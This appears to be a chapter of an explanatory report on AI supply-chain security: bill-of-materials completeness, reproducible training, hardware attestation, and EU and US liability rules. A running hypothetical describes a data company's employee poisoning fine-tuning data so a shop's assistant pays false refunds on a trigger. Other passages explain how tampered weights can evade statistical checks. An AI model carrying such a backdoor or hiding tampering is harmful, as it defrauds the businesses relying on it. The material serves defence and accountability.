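For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source generator from OWASP, a software security organisation. The generator collects what it can from a model's public page and scores the result out of 100.

The average score was 54, and no model scored above 68.7. The scores make the documentation look better than it is. Every model got the full 20 points for required fields such as the format's name and version, which the generator can fill in without help from the publisher.

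| Information | Share of AIBOMs that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Nearly every AIBOM had text in the description field and would have passed a check for empty fields, but only 211 of the descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

The zero for intended use is hard to believe, since many publishers explain what their models are for. The generator probably failed to extract it, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may affect which fields appear. The figures are a good guide to what a company gets from running the tool today, but they partly understate what publishers have written. The 39% may overstate how many models have a full list of their data, because a dataset field can be incomplete.

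### The four missing properties

Cesarano and Monperrus identify four properties that good ordinary software supply chains provide and AI supply chains lack.

Verifiability means a buyer can independently confirm that a component is what its producer claims. This is the hardest of the four to achieve for trained models, because the usual check is to rebuild the component and compare the result with the original.

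Versioning lets an operator fix all the parts of a system at versions that work together, and return to that combination later. Developers of ordinary software do this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. The shop's assistant also needs an adapter that matches its base model and instructions from the firm that suit the way the model writes, and no package manager checks either. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile that covers these parts too. It would work well for weights that the firm stores itself, but not for a hosted model that the supplier can withdraw.

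Observability means being able to detect a change in behaviour and trace it to the part that changed. An AI system may keep giving plausible but worse answers where an ordinary program would often fail with an error message. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a system whose search index, output filter and instructions all change within the same two weeks. Its answers get worse, but its speed and error rates look normal. An operator that had recorded the version of every part with each answer could compare the answers from before and after each change.

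Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a component and everything later made from it. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, which were designed for steps that give the same result each time, can't properly represent a merged or distilled model with several parents. Bills of materials describe individual components but don't connect them across companies. A supplier that won't publish those connections could still sign a narrow statement, such as one that it did not use LAION-5B, without revealing anything else about its data.

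### Why a mismatch usually proves nothing

Someone who doubts a program can often rebuild it from its source code and compare the result with the published file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, come out identical in Debian's continuous rebuild tests. If a package that normally matches stops matching, something is probably wrong.

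Repeating a training run usually gives different weights, mainly because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds the result from 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. AI processors add many values in parallel, and the order can depend on timing and on how many processors share the work. The small differences accumulate over many training steps.

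The strength of a mismatch as evidence of tampering is the ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{mismatch}\mid\text{tampered})}{P(\text{mismatch}\mid\text{honest})}$$

Suppose tampering always makes a rebuilt package differ from the published one. Without tampering, a randomly chosen Debian package has less than a 4% chance of such a mismatch, so a mismatch is more than 25 times as likely if the package was tampered with. Repeating an ordinary training run almost always produces a different model, whether or not anyone tampered with the original, so a mismatch there is no evidence either way. An attacker who broke into a developer's training cluster could therefore produce a backdoored model with valid signatures and provenance records, and nobody could expose it by repeating the training.

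### Checking the repeatable steps separately

Cesarano and Monperrus consider it most practical for an outsider to repeat every step except training and compare hashes. This works because preparing the data, converting files and compressing the weights can all give the same result every time. Training would need another kind of evidence.

Liu and Tsai tested this on weight compression. GGUF files often hold compressed weights and often come from someone other than the model's developer. The developer's signature covers the original weights, so it doesn't show whether the compressed file was made from those weights. Whoever compressed the weights could sign the new file, but a dishonest person could sign a backdoored file just as easily.

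Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories. None recorded enough about how the publisher had made the files for an outsider to recreate them from the record alone, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Even in four repositories that disclosed more than most, the published information was not enough to recreate any of the main compressed files. Liu and Tsai then worked out two missing settings, one of which controlled how the compiler rounds a multiplication followed by an addition. With both settings, seven of eight files matched the published versions exactly on ordinary PC processors, and five of eight did on ARM processors.

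This problem looks easy to fix. One compiler setting produced identical results on all the systems tested and raised the model's error measure by only 0.06%. But an exact match shows only that the weights were compressed as claimed. If the original weights contained a backdoor, the recreated file would contain it too.

### Comparing runs statistically

Another proposal allows for differences between honest training runs. An auditor repeats the training several times to measure the normal range, then checks whether the supplier's model falls within it.

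A small, deliberate change may also fall within the range of normal variation. Liu and Tsai measured this for compressed files, where differences that arise without tampering are much smaller than in training. A tamperer could make the smallest possible change to about 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly, without exceeding the normal variation. A targeted change to the part of the model that represents words also went undetected. The share of weights that could be changed without detection grows if the auditor has to allow for more kinds of computer.

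Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, make the same objection to statistical checks on training, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor. These checks are also expensive, since the auditor has to train a large model more than once to learn what is normal. They might catch a supplier that used a very different dataset, but they are a poor defence against a careful attacker.

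### Training that repeats exactly

Training with the usual software is not reproducible. In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus described this as inherent to training, but researchers have since shown that training can repeat exactly, even on different hardware.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone could replay any step of its first training stage and get identical bits. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every kind of processor, generates the same random numbers everywhere, and feeds in the data in the same sequence however many machines take part. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer. The team published the full dataset, the code and a copy of the weights from every 100th step.

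With exact replay, auditors no longer have to tolerate small differences, so a single undeclared document would change the result. Suppose training takes 100,000 steps and an attacker hides 250 undeclared documents in 250 different steps. Auditors who replay 1,000 random steps have about a 92% chance of hitting at least one of those steps. If all the documents are in one step, the chance is 1%. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to cover the whole run between them.

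The main obstacle has been the extra computing time. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Gensyn method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. The paper's own method, designed for cheaper training with 4-bit numbers, checks whether the processor could add a set of products without rounding, in which case the order of addition doesn't matter, and recalculates the other sums exactly. In a test of 200 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA processors. On AMD processors, the method made training steps 12% to 60% slower for larger inputs and up to 77% slower for smaller ones. Two hundred steps are far from a full training run, but this slowdown is much closer than Gensyn's to what a developer might accept.

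Large developers already have a reason to make training repeatable, because it helps them find their own mistakes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that gives repeatable results throughout training and use, with little loss of speed. That repeatability may not carry over to other hardware. PyTorch's repeatable mode, for instance, guarantees the same results only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

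An outsider also needs the data to replay the training, and DeepSeek, like most developers, discloses only part of its data. A developer could let an auditor replay training on the developer's premises. An exact match would prove that the developer used the declared data and nothing else. The replay would still match if the declared data included the kettle conversations.

Running a trained model is easier to reproduce than training it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that most models gave identical results when the processor type, software versions, number format and division of work between processors were the same. If a hosting company disclosed these details, an auditor with the weights could rerun its calculations and check them far more precisely than by comparing the style of its answers.

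### Attestation by secure hardware

The remaining approach relies on the processor's own record of what it ran. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces to the chip's maker. A remote customer can verify the signature before trusting the result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA now extends this protection to its AI processors and encrypts the connections between them.

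For training, the hardware could sign a statement linking the training program, the hash of the dataset and the finished weights. The developer could show this statement to a customer without publishing the data. The customer would still have to trust the chip's maker. They would also have to trust the program, because hardware can correctly attest to software that has a flaw, such as the one that let in NEAR AI's intruder.

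Researchers have built prototypes, but none at the scale of the largest training runs. *Atlas* (2025), a system for recording a model's history, left training across several protected machines as future work that would need new protocols. *PAL\*M* (2026) covers large generative models and both ordinary and AI processors. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes training a large model entirely inside the protected part of an ordinary processor as often impractical. Its design keeps the important checks there, sends the heavy calculation to a faster, unprotected processor, and repeats random samples of the work to catch cheating. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns of substantial overhead, especially for training.

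### Whether anyone uses the lists

Sceptics of bills of materials argue that companies produce them to satisfy a customer and nobody reads them. Some evidence supports this. The practitioners at Rahman and colleagues' meeting already had more warnings about vulnerable packages than they could handle, and different scanners gave conflicting results. A longer bill of materials would add to those warnings. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* recommends AI bills of materials to water utilities, but many utilities have no security staff to read them.

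CISA explains that a signature on a component list shows that nobody has changed the list since its author signed it, but not that the list is accurate or complete. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says its component list for AI is not sufficient by itself and wants companies to connect it to tools that look for known vulnerabilities.

Component lists are most useful on the day someone announces a flaw, so they are worth keeping even if nobody reads them every week. With an SBOM for each controller, operators could have searched by name for a hidden runtime such as ProConOS or CODESYS. After the LiteLLM attacks, a company could have searched its lists for the infected versions, including in products where another package had installed LiteLLM.

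CISA reports that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster to newly disclosed flaws but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, because an operator with SBOMs for 40 products can search them all in seconds instead of asking each supplier and waiting for a reply. The supplier can then add a notice stating whether the flaw affects the product, which can save the operator from investigating a component that the product doesn't use in a dangerous way.

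Finding an affected product is easier than confirming that a product is unaffected. Suppose eight of the 40 products contain the faulty library and each of their lists has a 90% chance of including it. The search finds about seven of the eight on average, but the chance that it misses at least one is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). The operator would still know about most of the affected products on the first day and could start repairs while it questioned the remaining suppliers.

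The same search would find much less for AI datasets. Suppose 100 of the models in Erfan and colleagues' sample had used a dataset that turned out to be poisoned. If their publishers declared data at the average rate, the search would find at most about 39 of them. The software firm can improve its own chances by keeping the hash of every dataset it buys and a list of the models it trained on each. If the data company later admitted to the kettle conversations, the firm would know which version of the assistant to withdraw.

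## Who is responsible when the parts come from different companies

If the software firm traced false refunds to the data company's conversations, it would know which version of the assistant to withdraw. The shop would still want its money back, and each company could argue that another should have caught the fault. Standards, laws and contracts divide responsibility among the companies, and the industrial standards do so in the most detail.

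### What IEC 62443 asks of each party

The IEC 62443 standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory, so an operator that wants to rely on them usually has to write the relevant parts into its contracts.

| Part | Mainly for | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-1 | Supplier | How the supplier develops products, handles reported flaws and writes instructions for secure installation |
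| 4-2 | Supplier | The security functions of a single component, such as its login |
| 2-4 | Integrator and maintenance firm | The security work they must be able to do, such as managing accounts, backups and remote access |
| 3-3 | Integrator | The security functions of the whole system |
| 3-2 | Operator, usually with the integrator | Dividing the plant into zones and setting a target level for each |
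| 2-1 | Operator | Running a security programme for the life of the plant |

A plant can buy only components certified to part 4-2 and still end up with an insecure system. The supplier may have assumed that something else in the plant, such as a firewall, would provide a protection the device lacks. Part 4-1 requires the supplier to explain such assumptions, but this helps only if the integrator reads the explanation and acts on it. At the Polish wind farms, a default account on the protection relays stayed open because the installer hadn't followed Hitachi's recommendations.

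Other weaknesses appear only when there are many devices. Suppose a plant has 40 certified controllers, each with its own list of accounts, and an engineer leaves. Every controller lets the operator delete the engineer's account, as its certificate requires. If each deletion has a 99% chance of happening, there is a 33% chance that at least one account survives (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). None of the controllers is faulty, but the integrator could have prevented the problem by connecting them all to one central list of accounts.

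### An integrator's duty for AI

AI has no widely used counterpart to part 2-4. ETSI's baseline cyber security requirements for AI, a European specification from April 2025, assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians, among others. It classes both the company that trained a model and a company that adapts it as developers. But the software firm, unlike the original developer, can't examine the training data.

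The firm also changes its components more than a plant's integrator does. An integrator sets a controller's options and loads a control program, but normally leaves the firmware as the supplier tested it. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour, so the developer's safety test results no longer apply to the model the shop receives. Only the firm can repeat those tests on the finished assistant.

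Plants commonly test a new system twice, at the integrator's workshop before delivery and again on site. The shop could similarly ask the firm to run the assistant first with the payment plugin disconnected, then with real customers and a very low daily limit on refunds. If the last part of the firm's fee depended on both tests, the firm would have a good reason to take them seriously.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

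The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include industrial controllers and software. It makes the manufacturer responsible for the whole product, including parts it bought from others. A manufacturer that adds another company's component must take care that the component doesn't make the product insecure. If it finds a flaw in the component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains it.

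Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. A manufacturer must now report a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident that affects a product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines:

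- An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the problem.
- A fuller notification is due within 72 hours.
- The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month.

Reporting covers old products too, which matters a great deal in plants with decades-old equipment. The duty applies even if the manufacturer no longer supports the product, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But the manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for flaws.

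These reports should help with suppliers that don't disclose weaknesses they know about, but only once attackers have started using those weaknesses. The CODESYS flaws published in November 2026 would not have triggered a mandatory report, because nobody had found evidence of attacks. The October attack on LiteLLM fits the rule better, since the attacker put malware into an official release, but its developers' duty to report it would depend on whether they supply the software commercially in the EU.

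The Act applies less clearly to AI than to controllers. It covers an online service only as the remote part of a product, such as the server behind a smart lock. A model inside a device is covered, but the same model rented over the Internet may not be. In July 2026 the Commission published guidance on remote processing, among other subjects. It contains 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. The guidance isn't binding, though Jones Day expects the authorities to consult it.

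### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk systems on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a job or a loan and acting as a safety component in the supply of water, heating or electricity, but not answering questions about washing machines.

Article 25, reproduced as amended in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, sets out when someone else becomes the provider. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the shop started using the assistant to assess which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has never trained a model.

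The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the original provider must help the new one by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale might be enough to rule this out, so suppliers will presumably include one.

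Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools, services or other components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added AI models to this list and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies). The article doesn't mention datasets, but a data company could probably count as supplying a component or service.

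Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The developers of an open-source gateway library would therefore need no agreement with the firm, but the base model's developer would need one, even if the model was free. It is unclear how this will work when anyone can download the model anonymously, though standard terms on the download page might be enough.

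In December 2026, nobody yet has to sign such an agreement, because Article 25 is among the rules that the amendment postponed.

| Date | What applies in the EU |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties of general-purpose model developers, with more time for models already on the market |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting duties |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit checks, including Article 25 |
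| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A shop that began its credit checks before December 2027 could avoid the rules for some time.

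Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the delay did not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. These developers must give companies that build on their models information about the models' capabilities and limits, although many free and open-source models are exempt. Developers outside the EU have the same duties if they put their models on the European market. For the shop's ordinary assistant, this documentation is more useful than Article 25 because the firm can ask for it now.

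A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its cybersecurity requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so a controller maker should not have to prove the same thing twice. But a certificate for the controller's software would be poor evidence that the training data was not poisoned unless the assessment covered poisoning.

### US defence contracts

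The US Department of Defense can require companies to meet security rules before they sell to it. Since November 2025 it has been phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires contractors to show that they protect certain government information. Contractors must apply the same requirement to subcontractors that handle that information. The scheme mainly protects information on contractors' computers, so certification is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

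Congress addressed AI more directly in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year. The section orders the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft, and to require contractors to follow the framework. The order applies to the department, so a contractor's duties depend on the terms the department writes. The shop would benefit only if suppliers gave their other customers the same protection.

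### One failure under the present rules

Suppose that in December 2026 the assistant pays 1,500 false refunds over ten days to people who mention the brand of kettle. The average refund is €40, so the shop loses €60,000. The firm sold the assistant to the shop as a program and did not build in a daily limit on refunds. An employee of the data company had planted the kettle conversations.

| Who owes | To whom | What they owe |
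| --- | --- | --- |
| The people who made false claims | The shop | The money, if the shop can find them |
| The software firm | The shop | Whatever their contract promises, and probably compensation if a competent firm would have limited refunds |
| The data company | The software firm | Whatever the sales contract promises about the data |
| The data company | The shop | Usually nothing under contract, since they have none with each other |
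| The base model's developer | The software firm | Documentation of the model, unless it is exempt, but no compensation, because the base model was sound |
| The gateway library's developers | The software firm | Nothing, because the library worked |
| The software firm | The authorities | A report under the Cyber Resilience Act, if the firm counts as the manufacturer |

If the firm discovers the fraud at 9 a.m. on Monday, its early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and its fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The firm could argue that a hidden rule in a model isn't the kind of flaw the Act covers, though the argument would be weak because criminals are using the rule to steal money. Still, regulators have had little time to settle such cases.

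Most of the rest depends on the contracts. Suppose the firm's contract limits its liability to a year's fees (€24,000), and the data company's limits its liability to the price of the dataset (€3,000). If both limits hold and nobody recovers money from the fraudsters, the shop bears €36,000 of the loss, the firm €21,000, and the data company, where the tampering happened, only €3,000, or 5%. Courts in many countries won't enforce such a limit against deliberate wrongdoing, so the firm might recover more. It would have to prove that the conversations were already in the dataset when the firm received it, which is much easier if it kept the original file.

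Product liability law would not compensate a business for money that its own AI assistant paid out. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a component's maker liable as well as the manufacturer. But it compensates people only for injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data.

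If the same assistant had been assessing customers' credit in 2028, the shop would have more legal duties. As provider, it would need written agreements with its suppliers, and as the system's user, it would have to assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. Those logs could show when the false decisions began. Article 25 requires the agreements to cover information, access and assistance but leaves compensation to the parties, so the agreements might not specify who pays.

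### What official guidance tells buyers to ask

Buyers can use two sets of government guidance to work out what to settle before signing a contract. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), published that January with agencies from several countries, is for buyers of industrial equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) leads the guidance on AI supply chains, and eight agencies now support the March 2026 version.

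| Subject | Industrial guide | AI advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | Does the product come with a list of its software and hardware parts? | Where does the training data come from, and is there a bill of materials? |
| Tampering | Can the product prevent or detect it? | How does the supplier know that nobody has tampered with the data or the model? |
| Default settings | Are all security features in every version, with no default passwords? | No separate question |
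| Repairs | Are fixes free for a stated support period? | Will suppliers report and respond to flaws and incidents? |
| Independence | Can the operator maintain and change the product without the supplier? | What does the contract require for continuity of service? |
| The buyer's data | Does the product share or sell it? | Can the supplier train on it? |
| Inspection | Does the warranty unnecessarily restrict security testing? | Does the contract give the buyer audit rights? |

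The industrial questions are easier to check. A buyer can look for a default password or find out whether installing a firewall voids the warranty. CISA also names a benchmark, security level 3 of IEC 62443-4-2 and 3-3, though auditors can disagree about what that level means.

The AI advice has buyers ask about the right dangers but gives them less help in judging the replies. If the firm asks how a developer keeps poisoned data out of its model, the developer can truthfully answer that it filters the data, and the firm will have learned almost nothing. The firm would learn more by asking which backdoor tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, and what result would have stopped the release.

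The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to choose trusted and reputable sources also has limits, and the directorate acknowledges that following it does not remove all the risk. A good reputation is a reason to shortlist a supplier, but relying on it instead of checking is default trust. The directorate's recommendation to quarantine and test outside data before using it is more useful. The software firm can do that with the support conversations even if the data company refuses to answer questions.

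Buyers shouldn't have to do all this alone. CISA points out that attackers increasingly choose a product to attack and then go after whoever owns it, as they did with the Unitronics controllers. The burden of defending the product falls mostly on operators, although manufacturers are better placed to improve it. For example, a manufacturer can remove a default password once for all its customers.

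### A small buyer and a large supplier

Both sets of guidance assume the supplier wants the buyer's business enough to answer. A national power company may be able to make a controller manufacturer change its terms, but a shop paying a few hundred euros a month to a major AI company almost certainly can't.

Suppliers have practical reasons to refuse as well. If 10,000 customers each used their audit rights for two days a year, the supplier would host 20,000 days of audits, or about 80 audits at once every working day. Small buyers should therefore ask for a recent independent audit report that the supplier can give to everyone, and check whether it covers the training data.

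The shop can probably get the supplier's published documentation, its standard data-protection terms and a choice of model version. It is unlikely to get a list of training datasets, a personal audit or full compensation for lost business. If it needs one of these, it has to choose another supplier or keep the model out of decisions that could cause serious harm.

It has more bargaining power with the software firm, for which it may be an important customer. It could ask the firm to build the refund limit, keep copies of purchased data, pass on security warnings within a day and carry insurance. None of these requires the large supplier's consent. The firm could also join other small customers in asking a supplier for better terms, or use a reseller large enough to negotiate them, although that adds another company that could fail.

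### How organisations divide these duties in practice

Plexal and GCSCC looked at this from the buyers' side in their March 2026 study. They used a multiple-choice survey, a review of published work and a September 2025 workshop for 17 people from ten organisations, including government, Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them.

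The participants said that accountability was unclear across the supply chain and that they had little information about how their suppliers handle security. They also found it hard to get assurance from suppliers because the standards and measurements for it are missing. Joint projects were a particular problem because organisations share data, models or infrastructure without managing the risks together, and unclear contracts then make it difficult to respond to an incident. Employees also use AI tools that their security teams don't know about, so nobody has assigned any duties for those tools.

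Some organisations respond by changing vendors. In the small survey, 28% of respondents, which would be five people, had done so because of problems with trust or compliance. Many respondents worked for technology or security companies, and the participants included people from both organisations behind the study.

The study is better evidence of which duties experienced people find unclear than of how often each arrangement occurs. It did not compare contracts or follow an incident to see who paid. But if large companies with their own security staff struggle to draw these boundaries, small companies probably do too.

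### Who should bear the loss

One view is that liability should fall on whoever can inspect the component most cheaply. Legal scholars call this party the "cheapest cost avoider", a term associated with Guido Calabresi's work on accident law. Suppose it costs a developer €2 million to examine a base model's training data thoroughly, and 5,000 integrators use the model. If each integrator spent €10,000 testing the model from outside, they would spend €50 million in total and still learn less. Making the developer liable for poisoned data would give it a reason to examine the data.

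By the same reasoning, the integrator may be better placed to take a different precaution. The software firm knows that the shop sells kettles and that a normal day's refunds total about €15,000, which the base model's developer doesn't know. The firm could also build the refund limit in a few days, but it would have less reason to do so if the developer had to pay for every loss.

Others would put liability on the integrator, the company that profits from joining the parts. The integrator chose the parts, decided what the system could do and usually has a contract with the operator. The operator can then make one claim and leave the integrator to recover money from its suppliers, which is much simpler for a victim who doesn't know which part failed. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly makes the manufacturer responsible for the components inside its product.

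The drawback of holding integrators liable is that they may be too small to pay. If a firm with €200,000 in assets causes a loss of €2 million, it can pay at most a tenth, so the other €1.8 million gives it no reason to be more careful. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer might refuse to cover an assistant with unlimited access to a payment account. But premiums could drive small integrators out of the market and leave buyers with fewer, larger suppliers.

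Open-source developers have the strongest case against broad liability. Many earn nothing from their software and can't know who uses it. If new legal duties led maintainers to abandon 1% of the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted, companies would have to replace or take over about 115 of them. Abandoned packages are also a security problem because nobody repairs their flaws.

EU law already takes this concern into account. The Cyber Resilience Act generally exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, and gives lighter duties to "stewards", organisations such as foundations that support open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards will also use the EU's reporting system once their duties apply, according to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a page by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA.

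The case for exempting open-source developers is weaker for a large company that gives away a model and earns money from hosting it or from related products. The company has the training data and often the staff to examine it, while integrators can't examine it themselves. The AI Act doesn't extend its open-source exception to general-purpose models, which is reasonable for such a company but harsh on a university that publishes a model together with all its data. A fairer rule would consider whether the developer makes money from the model and whether it has given others the means to inspect it.

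The fairest division would probably have the data company pay most of the shop's €60,000 loss, because its employee planted the conversations and it controlled who could edit them. The firm should pay a smaller share for leaving refunds unlimited. The shop should be able to collect the whole amount from the firm first, and the firm should be insured in case the data company can't pay its share.
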